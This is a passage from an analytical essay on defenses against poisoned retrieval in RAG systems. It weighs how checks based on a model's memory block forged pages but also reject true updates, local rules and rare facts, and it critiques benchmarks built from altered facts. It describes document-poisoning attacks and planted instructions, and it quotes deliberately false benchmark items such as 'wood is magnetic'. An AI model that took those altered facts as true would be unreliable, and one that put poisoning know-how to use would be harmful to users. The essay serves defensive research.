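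The finding about size is now out of date. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separated the facts a model has stored from those it can recall. They tested storage by having the model continue the article's text from just before the answer, and recall by asking about the fact in four ways without that text. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. But when it answered immediately, it could recall only 63% of the rare facts it had stored, against 85% of the popular ones. Letting it reason first raised these figures to about 83% and 96%. All of these facts come from Wikipedia, so a model would probably do worse on the drainage board.

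The prior checks in Astute RAG and TrustRAG have the model write its passage from the question alone, when its recall of rare facts is weakest. A model may fail to produce a name but still recognize it on a page. Similarly, Calderon and colleagues found that models produced fewer right answers when questions were reversed, for instance by asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played. The models still picked the right answer from a list just as easily. A check that showed the model the page before asking what it knew might reject fewer true pages, though a forged page could then influence the answer too.

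*With Argus Eyes* (2026) finds that embedding-based retrievers also work less well for rare subjects, so retrieval doesn't fully make up for what the model lacks. When the right page turns up, it may be the only one. In the *Chipmunks* example, four pages together overrode the model's false memory, but a search is unlikely to find four pages about the chairman of a drainage board.

### Absent, weak and confidently wrong

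When a model hasn't learned a fact, its prior may be absent (the model declines to answer), weak (its guess is only slightly more probable than the alternatives), or confidently wrong.

In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked 20 models to list everything they knew about subjects from Wikipedia, and allowed them to return an empty list. GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training made it reluctant to discuss people, in which case it may have known more than it listed. If a model declines in this way under Astute RAG, it provides no prior knowledge that could contradict a retrieved page, whether true or forged, and the system has to rely on whatever other evidence it uses.

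How often a model lacks a prior can depend on its reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.6 returned an empty list for 90 of 500 subjects at low effort and for 15 at high effort. It covered more of the known facts at high effort, but the share of its statements that the reference documents supported fell from 71% to 54%. Unsupported statements aren't always false, but extra reasoning seems to make the model invent some answers where it would otherwise have given none, as well as helping it recall some rare facts.

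Weak priors often come from patterns. Mallen and colleagues found that models could guess some facts, such as a person's country, from the subject's name, and that they tended to give the most common answer when few were possible, such as red for a color. These guesses are right often enough to look like knowledge. They are wrong for exceptions, such as an artist from Chile with a Polish surname, and a page about the exception then contradicts the prior. As with the drainage board's chairman, a check on the probability gap may let such a page through where a written passage would count against it.

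A model's prior can be confidently wrong. In an example from Giordano and Razniewski, GPT-5.4 named Bruce Goff as the architect of the Donald L. Conner House and placed the house in Norman, Oklahoma, but the reference text contradicted both claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the architect and address right. A model can make the same kind of mistake by confusing namesakes, for example by giving an obscure composer the birthplace of a famous footballer. Models also invent facts about things that don't exist. Of 100 made-up subjects, including an international airport in Andorra, GPT-5.4 supplied facts for 22, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked about rare topics often give fluent but false answers instead of expressing uncertainty.

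A numerical check doesn't solve this problem. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines cases in which a model gave a wrong answer a probability of at least 95%. With Mistral-7B, the right answer's token had a median rank of 42nd on PopQA, compared with 6th on TriviaQA. The 41 tokens ranked 2nd to 42nd share at most 5% of the probability, so the 42nd has at most 0.05/41, or about 0.0012. If the true name is a single token, then

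$$g \ge \ln\frac{0.95}{0.0012} \approx 6.7$$

This exceeds the threshold of 6 that Metales and Grabenheinrich used, so their check would hold back the true name in at least half of these PopQA cases. A name with several tokens could still pass.

| Prior | Model's answer about the drainage board | Effect on a true page | Effect on a poisoned page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | "I don't know" | None | None |
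| Weak | A guess with a low probability | A numerical check usually accepts it; a written guess may count against it | Much the same |
| Confidently wrong | A firm but false name | The check tends to reject it | The check tends to reject it, but the answer is still wrong |

The earlier formula for net effect must be changed for the last cell because it assumed that the model gives a correct answer after it rejects a lie. If the model's prior is confidently wrong, rejecting the lie only replaces the attacker's false answer with the model's own, which lowers the attack success rate without improving accuracy.

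Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions about obscure subjects, each with one retrieved claim, and ten of the claims are poisoned. Suppose also that the model's prior is right on 25% of the questions, absent on 40% and confidently wrong on 35%. A check that rejected every claim contradicting the prior would save two or three correct answers from poisoning but lose about 347 others because the prior is wrong. On these invented numbers, a prior check looks far more harmful than helpful for rare facts.

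### Why Astute RAG still did better on PopQA

Wang and colleagues found that Astute RAG raised accuracy on PopQA with three of their four models and left it unchanged with the fourth. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when nobody is attacking the system.

| Model | No retrieval | Ordinary RAG | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.8 | 36.0 | 44.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.3 | 33.7 | 40.5 |
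| Mistral-Large | 24.7 | 36.0 | 42.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 23.0 | 32.6 | 32.6 |

The invented example wrongly assumes that every question comes with a page that answers it. Real search results are much worse, and even a model's patchy memory can fill some of the gaps. The percentages fit a sample of 178 PopQA questions, which implies that Gemini answered 60 correctly with ordinary RAG. Filtering irrelevant text out of the retrieved pages raised this to 61, and adding a passage written from the model's memory, then filtering, raised it to 72. The full Astute RAG procedure also scored 72, so on this set the gain came from the memory passage and the filtering. Grouping and scoring conflicting claims added no correct answers on balance.

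Astute RAG can raise average accuracy and still get some questions wrong that ordinary RAG gets right. Claude answered 53 of the 178 PopQA questions correctly without documents, 64 with ordinary RAG and 79 with Astute RAG. Across the whole test, memory and retrieval conflicted on 19.2% of questions. At that rate, there would have been about 33 conflicts on PopQA. Ordinary RAG was right on 11 more questions than memory, so retrieval would have been right in 22 of the conflicts and memory in 11. If Astute RAG chose correctly about 80% of the time, as it did overall, it would have kept about nine correct answers from memory that ordinary RAG missed and lost about four that ordinary RAG had right.

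The other ten or so of the 15 extra correct answers would have to come from questions that Claude got wrong both with and without documents. Wang and colleagues report gains on such questions, apparently because the method can combine partial information from the documents and the model's own knowledge. So by this rough estimate, the score rose by 15 answers even though the system rejected about one in five of the true corrections it received. Someone who asked one of the four or so questions where it rejected a correction would have been better off with ordinary RAG. Mistral-Nemo's unchanged score could also be the result of gains and losses that cancel out.

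PopQA also includes well-known subjects, and Wang and colleagues didn't break down their results by popularity, so some of the gain may come from questions where the model's memory was good. Still, the result shows that a prior check doesn't always lower accuracy on a set with many rare facts.

### Biographies

A biography includes many facts about one person, some much better known than others. Shen and colleagues tested biography writing with 50 people who have Wikipedia articles. GPT-4o wrote a reference biography from each article, then rated the tested model's version for accuracy, coverage and coherence. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test but had DeepSeek do the rating. The table shows the average of the three ratings, out of 100, when there was no attack.

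| Model | Passages | Ordinary RAG | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 81.0 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50 | 81.2 | 73.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 72.9 | 66.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 50 | 69.0 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 | 72.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50 | 67.9 | 61.0 |
| DeepSeek | 10 | 80.0 | 88.9 |
| DeepSeek | 50 | 80.7 | 86.4 |

Astute RAG made the biographies worse with all three of Shen and colleagues' models. With DeepSeek it made them better, and the accuracy rating rose from 77.2 to 87.8 with ten passages. The strength of each model's prior doesn't explain this well. On short questions from Natural Questions, the pattern was nearly the opposite, as DeepSeek did much worse and Llama-3.2-3B did better. If errors in a model's prior were overriding true pages, we would expect that model to do worse on both tasks.

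Astute RAG may be poorly suited to writing biographies. It chooses one answer from competing groups of documents, which suits a question like "Who directed this film?" but not a life story. A model that follows its prompt literally could drop a group that contains half of the person's career. Chen and colleagues' results for Grok-4-fast, which they report only under attack, look like a failure of this kind. With Astute RAG, the model's biographies scored 23 to 27 for relevance, which is low even compared with their accuracy ratings of 27 to 53. However, Wang and colleagues saw gains on another set of questions with long answers, so the method doesn't always fail on longer text.

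GPT-4o-mini's drop to 59.1 also looks unstable. When Shen and colleagues planted a malicious instruction in the last of the ten passages, the model's score with Astute RAG rose to 63.9. With 50 passages, a planted instruction in the middle raised it from 73.3 to 78.1. An attack shouldn't improve a biography, so differences of about five points may be noise. The 22-point drop is too large to dismiss as noise, but it doesn't show whether the model rejected true facts or just wrote a short or badly organized text.

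DeepSeek's gain is harder to interpret because DeepSeek rated its own work. Both teams also based their references on Wikipedia, which is in most models' training data. What a model remembers about a well-known person may therefore nearly match the reference, in which case a defense that relies on memory will score well.

The people in these tests aren't all obscure, and neither team separated the famous from the little-known. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) groups people by how often they are mentioned and finds that Llama 3.1 70B's biographies contain a substantially lower share of correct claims about rarely mentioned people than about frequently mentioned ones. Astute RAG could therefore improve biographies of famous people while making those of little-known people worse, and an average over 50 people would not show this.

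## Private records and specialist knowledge

A model can be accurate about a subject in general and still give a wrong answer about a particular organization. Most shops may accept returns for 30 days, but a customer of a shop that allows 45 needs that shop's figure. In the agency example the model's answer was out of date, and in the drainage board example it was a guess. Here the answer is true of shops in general but wrong for the shop in question.

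### True in general and wrong for one shop

Suppose a shop's chatbot answers from the shop's handbook, which allows 45 days for returns. Suppose also that 60% of comparable shops allow 30 days and 5% allow 45, and that the model's prior probabilities for these answers are 0.6 and 0.05. The model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often each answer is right. If it always answered "30 days" across 1,000 such shops, it would be right 600 times.

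Suppose that 1% of the handbooks give a wrong period, through a mistake or an attack. A chatbot that follows the handbook is right for 990 shops. A check that rejects every handbook that contradicts "30 days" corrects the answer for six shops but makes it wrong for 396, leaving the chatbot right for only 600. The model's 5% for 45 days is a good estimate before anyone reads the shop's handbook. It's a poor reason to reject a handbook that gives 45 days, because Price's formula puts the chance that the handbook is correct at 84% or more, even if every wrong handbook gives 45.

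A numerical check might accept this page. If each number is a single token, the gap is ln(0.6/0.05), or about 2.5, well below the threshold of 6. A written passage doesn't show the model's uncertainty, because at temperature 0 the model just gives 30 days. Both kinds of check have trouble with firmer norms. The usual adult maximum for paracetamol is 4 grams a day, and a ward for frail patients might set its own limit of 3. If the model gives "4" a probability of 0.95 and "3" only 0.002, the gap is 6.2, and the check holds back the ward's rule.

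The model writes its memory passage from the question alone, so the wording matters a lot. If a user asks about "our return period", the model may well answer "I don't know", because the question doesn't identify who "we" are. But if a nurse types "maximum daily dose of paracetamol", the model will write the textbook answer, because that sounds like a textbook question. The risk is therefore probably greatest when users leave out the local context because it seems obvious to them.

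If a company calls its payroll system Mercury, the model should discard a passage about the planet as clearly irrelevant. But *RAGSmith* (2025) notes that general-purpose embeddings cover internal acronyms and code names poorly, so the search may miss the page about payroll. The model would then have only its existing understanding of the name. The paper also notes that company documents change quickly and sometimes contradict one another, so agreement between pages is a weak test too.

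A system can mention the general norm while keeping it separate from the local rule. *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025) describes an assistant that answers questions about a company's privacy policy from passages of that policy. If the passages don't support an answer, it tells the user so. It may add general advice, but it marks this as not coming from the policy.

### Medicine

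BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, is the main specialist test in Wang and colleagues' paper on Astute RAG. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No retrieval | Ordinary RAG | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.4 | 58.0 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.8 | 55.2 | 58.0 |
| Mistral-Large | 43.7 | 55.9 | 58.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 34.3 | 49.0 | 49.3 |

Retrieval made most of the difference. The percentages fit a sample of 286 questions, so Astute RAG's advantage over ordinary RAG with Claude was six questions. A method that has Claude answer several times and then combines the answers scored 61.5% without a written memory passage, though it used about three times as many tokens. (With Mistral-Nemo, the same method scored only 36.0%.)

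These results are mildly reassuring about specialist knowledge that anyone can look up. They provide little evidence about a hospital ward's dosing rule, because Wang and colleagues took their passages from Google Search. The model's knowledge and the passages both came from public sources, so few of the conflicts can have involved a local exception to a general norm.

Local exceptions are common in medicine. For example, countries base their antibiotic guidelines partly on which drugs local bacteria resist. *GP or ChatGPT?* compared six chatbots with family doctors on 24 written cases, set in Ireland, the UK, the US and Norway. The doctors always referred to their own country's guideline. The chatbots referred to the relevant country's guideline much less reliably, and only 0–13% of the time for Norway. They did better at choosing an antibiotic, matching the national guideline in 59–100%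 of cases. Their priors were therefore more reliable on treatment than on which local rule applied.

*Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (Elchafei, Swain and colleagues, 2026) splits 1,500 medical questions into 11,007 smaller ones and labels 28.4% of the results "evidence overridden". The label applies when a model failed with the documents alone and succeeded once it could use its memory. It therefore mostly counts cases where memory helped, and the figure doesn't show that models often ignore medical documents, although it may seem to. Answers to the full questions were also better when models could combine documents and memory than when they had only the documents.

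### Law and finance

Law depends even more on place and date. A tenant's notice period may be two months in one country and three in another, so a model that applies the more common rule can be wrong about the tenant who is asking. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) describes an earlier test, *LawShift*, that used amendments to Chinese criminal law. The models reasoned from the old legal concepts in their training data instead of following the new provisions.

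Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, found the opposite weakness. They wrote 1,127 questions about how European Union laws repeal, correct or extend one another, and gave models the relevant documents with misleading changes, such as a different effective date. The models relied too much on the altered legal texts, even though the prompt allowed them to discount anything that looked misleading. The problem was worse than with altered medical texts, and worse in larger models. A model may retain a well-known offense from training but have no strong prior about when an obscure regulation took effect. If so, a prior check would block real amendments to famous laws while missing forged changes to obscure ones.

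In finance, a firm's documents may contain its own view of the market. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, gave six models equally strong arguments for buying and selling each of 427 large American stocks, ten times per stock. A score of 1 means that a model made the same choice every time. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.96 for energy stocks, while GPT-4.1 scored below 0.5 in every sector. Many models kept their preferences even when the opposing arguments were made stronger. A bank that wants advice in line with its own strategy could get advice that reflects the model's preferences instead. The test used opinions about public companies, so it doesn't show that models reject a bank's recorded facts.

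### Software and office documents

Updates are easier to test in code, because a program either runs or doesn't. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 changes to popular Python libraries and asked 11 models to write examples that used the new versions. All the models were trained on data from before 2024, so they are now old. When the models were given only a short description of the change, they adopted it in 75% of examples, and 43% of those examples ran. With the full documentation, these figures rose to 93% and 66%.

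Changes to existing functions were the hardest. Of these, 87% were adopted, and 58% of those adopted ran. Ashik and colleagues suggest that small changes to a familiar function conflict most with what the model learned in training. A company's own version of a public library would create the same situation, since most of its functions would work as they do in the public one.

However, the models rarely just reverted to the old interface. With the most helpful prompts, they failed to adopt the change in 195 of 2,970 examples, and they used only the old function in about 32 of those, or about 1% of all examples. In another 3% or so, they left out the change altogether, perhaps also from habit. Most of the remaining failures were mistakes in using the new version.

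The most helpful prompts had the model check its draft against the documentation and fix any differences. The share of adopted examples that ran rose from 66% to 74%. This is nearly the reverse of a prior check, which tests the document against what the model already believes.

Researchers have studied ordinary office documents less. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) tested 13 models on 983 business tasks, and the best model detected factual conflicts in only 44.3% of cases. Explicit instructions for handling conflicts helped. *EnronQA* (Ryan, 2025) contains 528,304 questions based on 103,638 emails from the energy company Enron. Testing Astute RAG on questions like these could measure the loss on internal facts fairly directly, although Enron's emails have been public for two decades and some models have probably trained on them.

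### Judges and the company's own answer

A company testing its chatbot often uses another model as the judge. The judge gets the question, the handbook's answer and the chatbot's reply, and marks whether the reply matches the handbook. If the judge relies on its prior belief over the handbook, it may mark "45 days" wrong even though that is the handbook's answer.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee and colleagues tested judges after replacing the reference answer with a wrong one. The judges did worst when the reply matched the replacement, so they were rejecting replies they should have accepted. GPT-4o lost 27 to 49 points of accuracy when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, and 8 to 22 points when it was a plausible one. GPT-5 lost at most 1.3 points on plausible replacements. A refund period of 45 days is much more like a plausible replacement than a random one.

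Firmer instructions to follow the reference helped GPT-4o only partly, cutting its loss on science questions with random replacements from 49 points to 34. Asking the model to reason step by step raised the loss to 66 points, apparently because it gave the model more room to rely on what it had learned in training. But a Qwen model trained to reason lost only 14 points on the same kind of test, compared with 49 for the ordinary version.

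*Task Matters* (2025) also found, in a check of 50 examples, that GPT-4o tended to favor its own knowledge when acting as a judge. It warns that stronger models may make the problem worse, but bases this on GPT-5.2's performance on other tasks. GPT-5's small losses are more direct evidence about judging, and they suggest the opposite. A company using an older or cheaper model as a judge should still have people check some of the model's verdicts on rules that differ from the norm.

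### Dangerous documents

Private collections can also contain lies and mistakes. If someone plants or mistypes a daily paracetamol limit of 40 grams, a model's general knowledge may be the only part of the system that could catch the error.

Models don't reliably use what they already know when a document contradicts it. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatments in real clinical trials with things such as heroin, mustard gas or a bowling ball, and asked nine models what the trials showed. The models mostly accepted the results when given the trial reports, but were more likely to answer that the effect was uncertain without them. Even with a sceptical prompt, the replacements raised the average share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points for every model.

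The test is a little unfair, since the questions began with "Given these studies" and a model could reasonably take that as a request to summarize them. Still, it suggests that a warning in the prompt isn't enough to make a model catch a dangerous dose. Having the model write down the normal dose first might work better, but Mo and colleagues didn't test that.

### Whether access control can replace the check

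*A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes access controls that companies already use to filter out documents a user lacks permission to see. These controls may limit how many people a false page reaches, but they don't restrict who can write one. To guard against poisoning, an organization needs separate limits on editing, such as requiring a pharmacist to approve every change to a dosing rule.

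The case for relying on access control is strongest where local rules often differ from the norm. In the shop example, the prior check would do as much good as harm only if 40% of the handbooks were wrong. No reasonable company's handbooks are wrong that often, so the check does more harm than good with or without access control.

Access control matters more when exceptions are rare. Suppose that only 10 wards in 1,000 depart from the usual dose. If 2% of the pages are wrong, a check that always prefers the usual dose corrects about 20 answers and introduces about 10 errors. If pharmacist approval cuts the share of wrong pages to 0.1%, the same check corrects one answer and still introduces 10 errors.

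The argument against this is that few collections are closed. Support tickets contain text from customers, and shared folders contain suppliers' documents and forwarded emails. An attacker may also steal an employee's account, and an authorized pharmacist can misplace a decimal point. An overdose may do far more harm than ten slightly wrong answers, in which case the check could be worth using even at 0.1%. Metales and Grabenheinrich found that misplaced trust in a collection was also harmful when attackers could plant matching sources.

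Some medical designs treat local documents as a separate source. *CLEAR* (2026) gets one answer from the model's memory, one from a human-curated local collection, and one from a fresh search. If the first two agree and the search contradicts them, a guard stops weak new evidence from overturning them, while an audit lets strong new evidence through. The guard should help against poisoned web pages. But it applies only when memory and the local collection agree, so it doesn't protect a ward's unusual rule that conflicts with the model's memory.

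*CURE-AI*, a proposed framework for clinical systems, has the system follow hospital protocol and suppress its own conflicting suggestion unless it calculates that following the protocol could endanger the patient. In that case, it stops and refers the decision to a clinician. Under such a rule, the ward's limit of 3 grams would normally stand, because it is more cautious than the usual 4, and a limit of 40 grams would go to a clinician. The system would still need a good estimate of the danger, based partly on the same general knowledge.

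## What tests with altered facts measure

To test whether a model relies on a document or its own memory, researchers often take a question that the model answers correctly from memory, change the answer in a passage, and ask the question with that passage. Such tests are simple to build in large numbers, but in many of them the answer scored as correct is false, so readers can easily mistake the results for evidence about defenses.

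### Three ways to alter a fact

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced ConFiQA, a set of 18,000 questions, in *Context-DPO*. They took facts about popular subjects from Wikidata, so that models would remember them well, and had GPT-4 write a short description containing each fact. Then they replaced the answer with another of the same type, such as a different country. In one item, the English footballer Bobby Moore is an American citizen and the Bosnian politician Željko Komšić is president of the United States. The question asks for the head of state of Moore's country of citizenship. The true answer is Charles III, but the answer key has Komšić.

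*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,900 questions, about 1,000 of which are grade-school science questions paired with several paragraphs of evidence that a language model invented for a wrong answer. For a question about why a tree branch floats on water, the passage describes iron-like compounds in wood, and the expected answer is that wood is magnetic. In the remaining questions, the model should reply "unknown" when the passage lacks the answer and "conflict" when the passage contradicts itself.

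*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tests models on facts altered by varying amounts. It has 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news, and multiplies many of the numbers in their reference pages by factors from 0.1 to 10. One question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The correct answer on the reference page is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 without the page. It corrected itself to 30 when it read the unaltered page. It also accepted an altered dose of 45, but stayed with 20 when the page gave 3, 12 or 300. ClashEval always counts the true answer as correct and includes unaltered pages, so it can count both the false information a model accepts and the corrections it rejects.

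### One answer with two scores

If an attacker had written the passage about Bobby Moore, research on poisoning would score the answers in nearly the opposite way from ConFiQA.

| Model's answer | ConFiQA | Poisoning test |
|---|---|---|
| Željko Komšić | Correct | The attack succeeded |
| Charles III | Wrong | The attack failed |
| The passage points to Komšić, but Moore was British, so it is Charles III | Wrong | The attack failed |

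The third answer is arguably the most useful to a reader, but ConFiQA gives no credit for a reply that includes the true answer.

When every passage is false, the share of answers that follow the passage is also the attack success rate. On ConFiQA's simplest questions, Llama-2-7B gave the altered answer 61.5% of the time and the true one 25.6%. GPT-4o gave the altered answer 12.1% of the time and the true one 56.7%. Bi and colleagues conclude that more advanced models tend to be less faithful to the text they are given, but a security researcher could conclude from the same numbers that those models are harder to poison.

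Which score matters depends on what the user wants to know. Someone who asks about a contract wants its actual terms, even if they are odd, while someone who asks why branches float wants the truth. Scores also depend on the prompt. Ming and colleagues tell the model to use only the information in the passage, so a model that answers "magnetic" may be following that instruction rather than being deceived. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 followed documents less when prompted to use its own reasonable judgment.

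Larger test suites have adopted FaithEval's scoring. *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety and security tests, counts following the altered passage as the right behavior. *HalluLens* (2025), which tests for made-up content, treats falling back on common knowledge as a failure. A system with a strong prior check could therefore lose safety points for resisting a falsehood. Some newer work avoids this problem. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model tested partly with legal work in mind, uses FaithEval without the altered facts. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's answers to two passages, one with the needed information and one without it, which requires no false text.

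### Methods that make a model follow the text

Context-DPO, a method from Bi and colleagues, trains a model on pairs of answers, one that follows an altered passage and one that gives the true fact, to make the first more likely. With Qwen2-7B, the share of altered answers rose from 24.0% to 74.3%, and the share of true ones fell from 43.3% to 11.6%. In a paper on poisoning, the same rise would count as a tripling of the attack success rate. Bi and colleagues found almost no change in factual accuracy, but they measured it on TruthfulQA without documents. The model had kept its factual knowledge but was now more likely to answer from a passage that contradicted it.

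Liu, Shang and Zhang, in *TruthfulRAG*, describe a method that works almost like a prior check in reverse. It extracts facts from the retrieved passages, links them into a network, and picks out chains of facts that bear on the question. It then measures the model's uncertainty with and without each chain. The measure is entropy, H, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly over possible next tokens. For a question q and a chain p,

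$$\Delta H_p = H(\text{answer} \mid q, p) - H(\text{answer} \mid q), \qquad \text{keep } p \text{ if } \Delta H_p > \tau$$

The threshold τ is 1 or 3, depending on the model. A chain that makes the model less certain may contradict what the model learned in training, so TruthfulRAG keeps the chain as a likely correction. A prior check would count the same contradiction against the chain.

The table gives accuracy on FaithEval, in percent.

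| Model | No documents | Ordinary RAG | TruthfulRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.6 | 61.3 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.2 | 53.1 | 73.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.3 | 61.9 | 81.9 |

The scores without documents are so low because the expected answers depend on the passages. GPT-4o-mini can presumably explain why branches float, but that doesn't help here. Similarly, on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, GPT-4o-mini without documents scored 11.2% when the answers were altered and 68.7% when they were real.

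Most of TruthfulRAG's gain on FaithEval comes from its network of facts rather than its uncertainty filter, since GPT-4o-mini still scored 69.3% when Liu and colleagues removed the filter. They didn't test the method against planted passages. A false passage that contradicts an answer the model gives confidently should also raise the model's uncertainty, in which case the filter would tend to keep it.

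In *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (October 2025), Tang, Ni and colleagues examined a method that converts each retrieved document into a small add-on to the model's weights. On 900 ConFiQA questions, all three models they tested gave more altered answers when they had both the add-on and the text of the altered passages than they did with ordinary RAG. With correct passages, the same combination raised a Qwen model's accuracy on HotpotQA from 67% to 81%. The method seems to make a model use its documents more, whether they are true or false. Tang and colleagues also report that it handles noise better, but they tested this with random passages on other subjects, which don't offer a false answer to the question.

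Conversely, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* that methods designed to make models more factual can make them overconfident and less faithful to the text they are given.

### Whether models resist implausible claims

In 2024, Wu and colleagues found that models are less likely to adopt a false value from a page when the value is less plausible. When their own answers were right and the page was wrong, GPT-4o followed the page 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. Both followed it less often when its value was further from their own answer. For every 10-percentage-point rise in the probability of a model's own answer, its chance of following the page fell by 1 to 4.5 points.

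In later tests, this resistance varied. When Mo and colleagues asked about altered medical trials, models mostly accepted even absurd treatments, confidently and without caveats. On FaithEval, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly without a passage, but chose the altered answer 47.5% of the time when given a passage with altered facts. Yet it gave the altered answer on only 12.1% of ConFiQA's simplest questions. The prompts probably explain much of this variation, since asking what some studies found invites less doubt than asking for the correct dose.

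Models can also be poor at telling true statements from false ones. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) reports a test in which two models classified 540 sentences as factual or counterfactual. DeepSeek labeled 44.7% of the altered sentences factual, while Kimi labeled 44.4% of the factual sentences counterfactual. A filter that relied on Kimi's labels would have rejected that share of the true sentences.

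### A prior check scored on both sides

Wu and colleagues also tried a simple prior check. The model answers once with the page and once from memory. The system ranks each answer by how probable its tokens were, relative to all answers produced the same way, and uses the answer from memory if it ranks higher.

The paper reports each type of error as a share of all conflicts, with false and true pages weighted equally, so doubling those figures gives the approximate error rate, in percent, for each kind of page before and after the check.

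| Model | Follows a false page | Keeps its own wrong answer when the page is right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 → 21 | 4 → 17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63 → 22 | 6 → 29 |
| Llama-3-8B | 53 → 22 | 4 → 38 |

The check stopped most of the false values but made the models reject several times as many corrections as before. Overall accuracy still rose for all three models, from 61.5% to 75.4% with GPT-4o, because the test has as many lies as corrections. With GPT-4o, the check prevented about 39 errors per 100 false pages and added about 13 per 100 true ones, so it does more good than harm if there is more than about one lie for every three corrections. The earlier football example had only one lie for every 20 real changes, so this check would make the answers worse there.

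The check does better than chance. If the system had switched to the answer from memory at random while rejecting as many corrections, GPT-4o's accuracy would have been only 57.5%. The probabilities help because models often assign lower probabilities to their wrong answers. For example, GPT-4o answered only 9% of the news questions correctly from memory, and the average probability of its answers to them was 0.47, compared with 0.88 for places. But the advantage should be smaller for a fact that has changed, such as the head of the agency, because the model assigns a high probability to its outdated answer.

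### What altered facts can predict about real updates

A high score for following altered passages is some evidence of how a system handles legitimate updates. If it accepts from one passage that wood is magnetic, it will probably also accept a plausible announcement of a new agency head. A low score is much weaker evidence. GPT-4o followed the altered passage on only 12% of ConFiQA's simplest questions, but in ClashEval, when the page it was given was right and its own answer was wrong, it followed the page 90% of the time. The two tests use different prompts and questions, and many of the wrong answers in ClashEval were weak guesses, but nobody could have predicted the 90% from the 12%.

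The Moore item includes a fact that has since changed. Its record lists Joe Biden as the real American head of state, which was correct when Bi and colleagues built the set. For a model whose training data ends in 2024, a page naming Donald Trump as president contradicts the prior just as the altered passage naming Komšić does. But many other pages also name Trump, and they mention an election and an inauguration date. The altered passage has no such support. It also leaves the rest of the description of Moore accurate, so a careful reader might notice the inconsistency.

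Other documents can change the results considerably. When Wu and colleagues added four similar documents to each question, the rate at which GPT-4o followed false values fell from 58% to 38%, while its rate for true ones fell only from 90% to 87%. Claude Opus didn't benefit in the same way, since its rate for false values fell only from 29% to 24% and its rate for true ones fell from 90% to 78%.

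Some tests include no cases in which the model should update. FaithEval's altered questions concern facts that will never change, such as why branches float, so a model that rejects the passage is always right about the world. Yigit-Sert scored only questions that the model had already answered correctly. That is a reasonable way to measure poisoning, but a system that ignored every document would get a nearly perfect score. Wu and colleagues included true corrections in ClashEval for this reason.

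### Tests built from real changes

If the passage is true, an answer that follows it is also correct, so the two scores no longer conflict. Results can be very different on such a test. *ParamMute* (2025) describes a method that suppresses the parts of a network most involved in recalling facts. The method improved faithfulness by an average of 54.63% on ConFiQA, but by only 6.17% on CoFaithfulQA, a set in which accurate passages conflict with the model's answers. The second gain may be smaller partly because models already followed the accurate passages more often, leaving less room for improvement.

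Recent news is another source of true passages. Tang and colleagues wrote questions about events that their models couldn't have known about, such as which bone the singer Tamar Braxton broke in an accident. Without the article, one model answered her ankle, but the correct answer was her nose. The combined method did best on these questions too. But most questions like this are about new events, not changed facts. Ashik and colleagues' test with changed Python libraries comes closer to testing changed facts, but it didn't include a prior-based check.

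A test of a defense needs false claims as well as true changes. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of models that debate one another, offers a useful scoring method. It measures how an instruction to be skeptical changes accuracy when some models have read a false passage, repeats the measurement with a true passage on the same question, and adds the two changes. However, the models could already answer most of the study's questions, so a true passage could do little to improve accuracy, and the test probably understates how much skepticism can reduce it.

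Few researchers have tested a prior-based defense on facts that really changed. Chen and colleagues' set of questions with changing answers comes closest, but its results don't include an update acceptance rate. Metales and Grabenheinrich invented the updates in their experiment. No one appears to have published an update acceptance rate for Astute RAG or TrustRAG on real changes.

Such a test could use matched pages. For each real appointment, the experimenters would copy the announcement that names B and change the name to C, another plausible candidate. They would run the defense on each version separately, with the same older pages. A defense that rejects both versions would have an attack success rate of zero but also an update acceptance rate of zero, so the experimenters would have to report both rates together.

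## How published evaluations hide the loss

Clean accuracy is the usual measure of how much a defense hurts performance when nobody is attacking. It can rise even if the defense rejects most legitimate updates, because it averages questions that depend on those updates with many that don't. TrustRAG is a good case to examine because its clean accuracy mostly went up.

### Where TrustRAG's gain comes from

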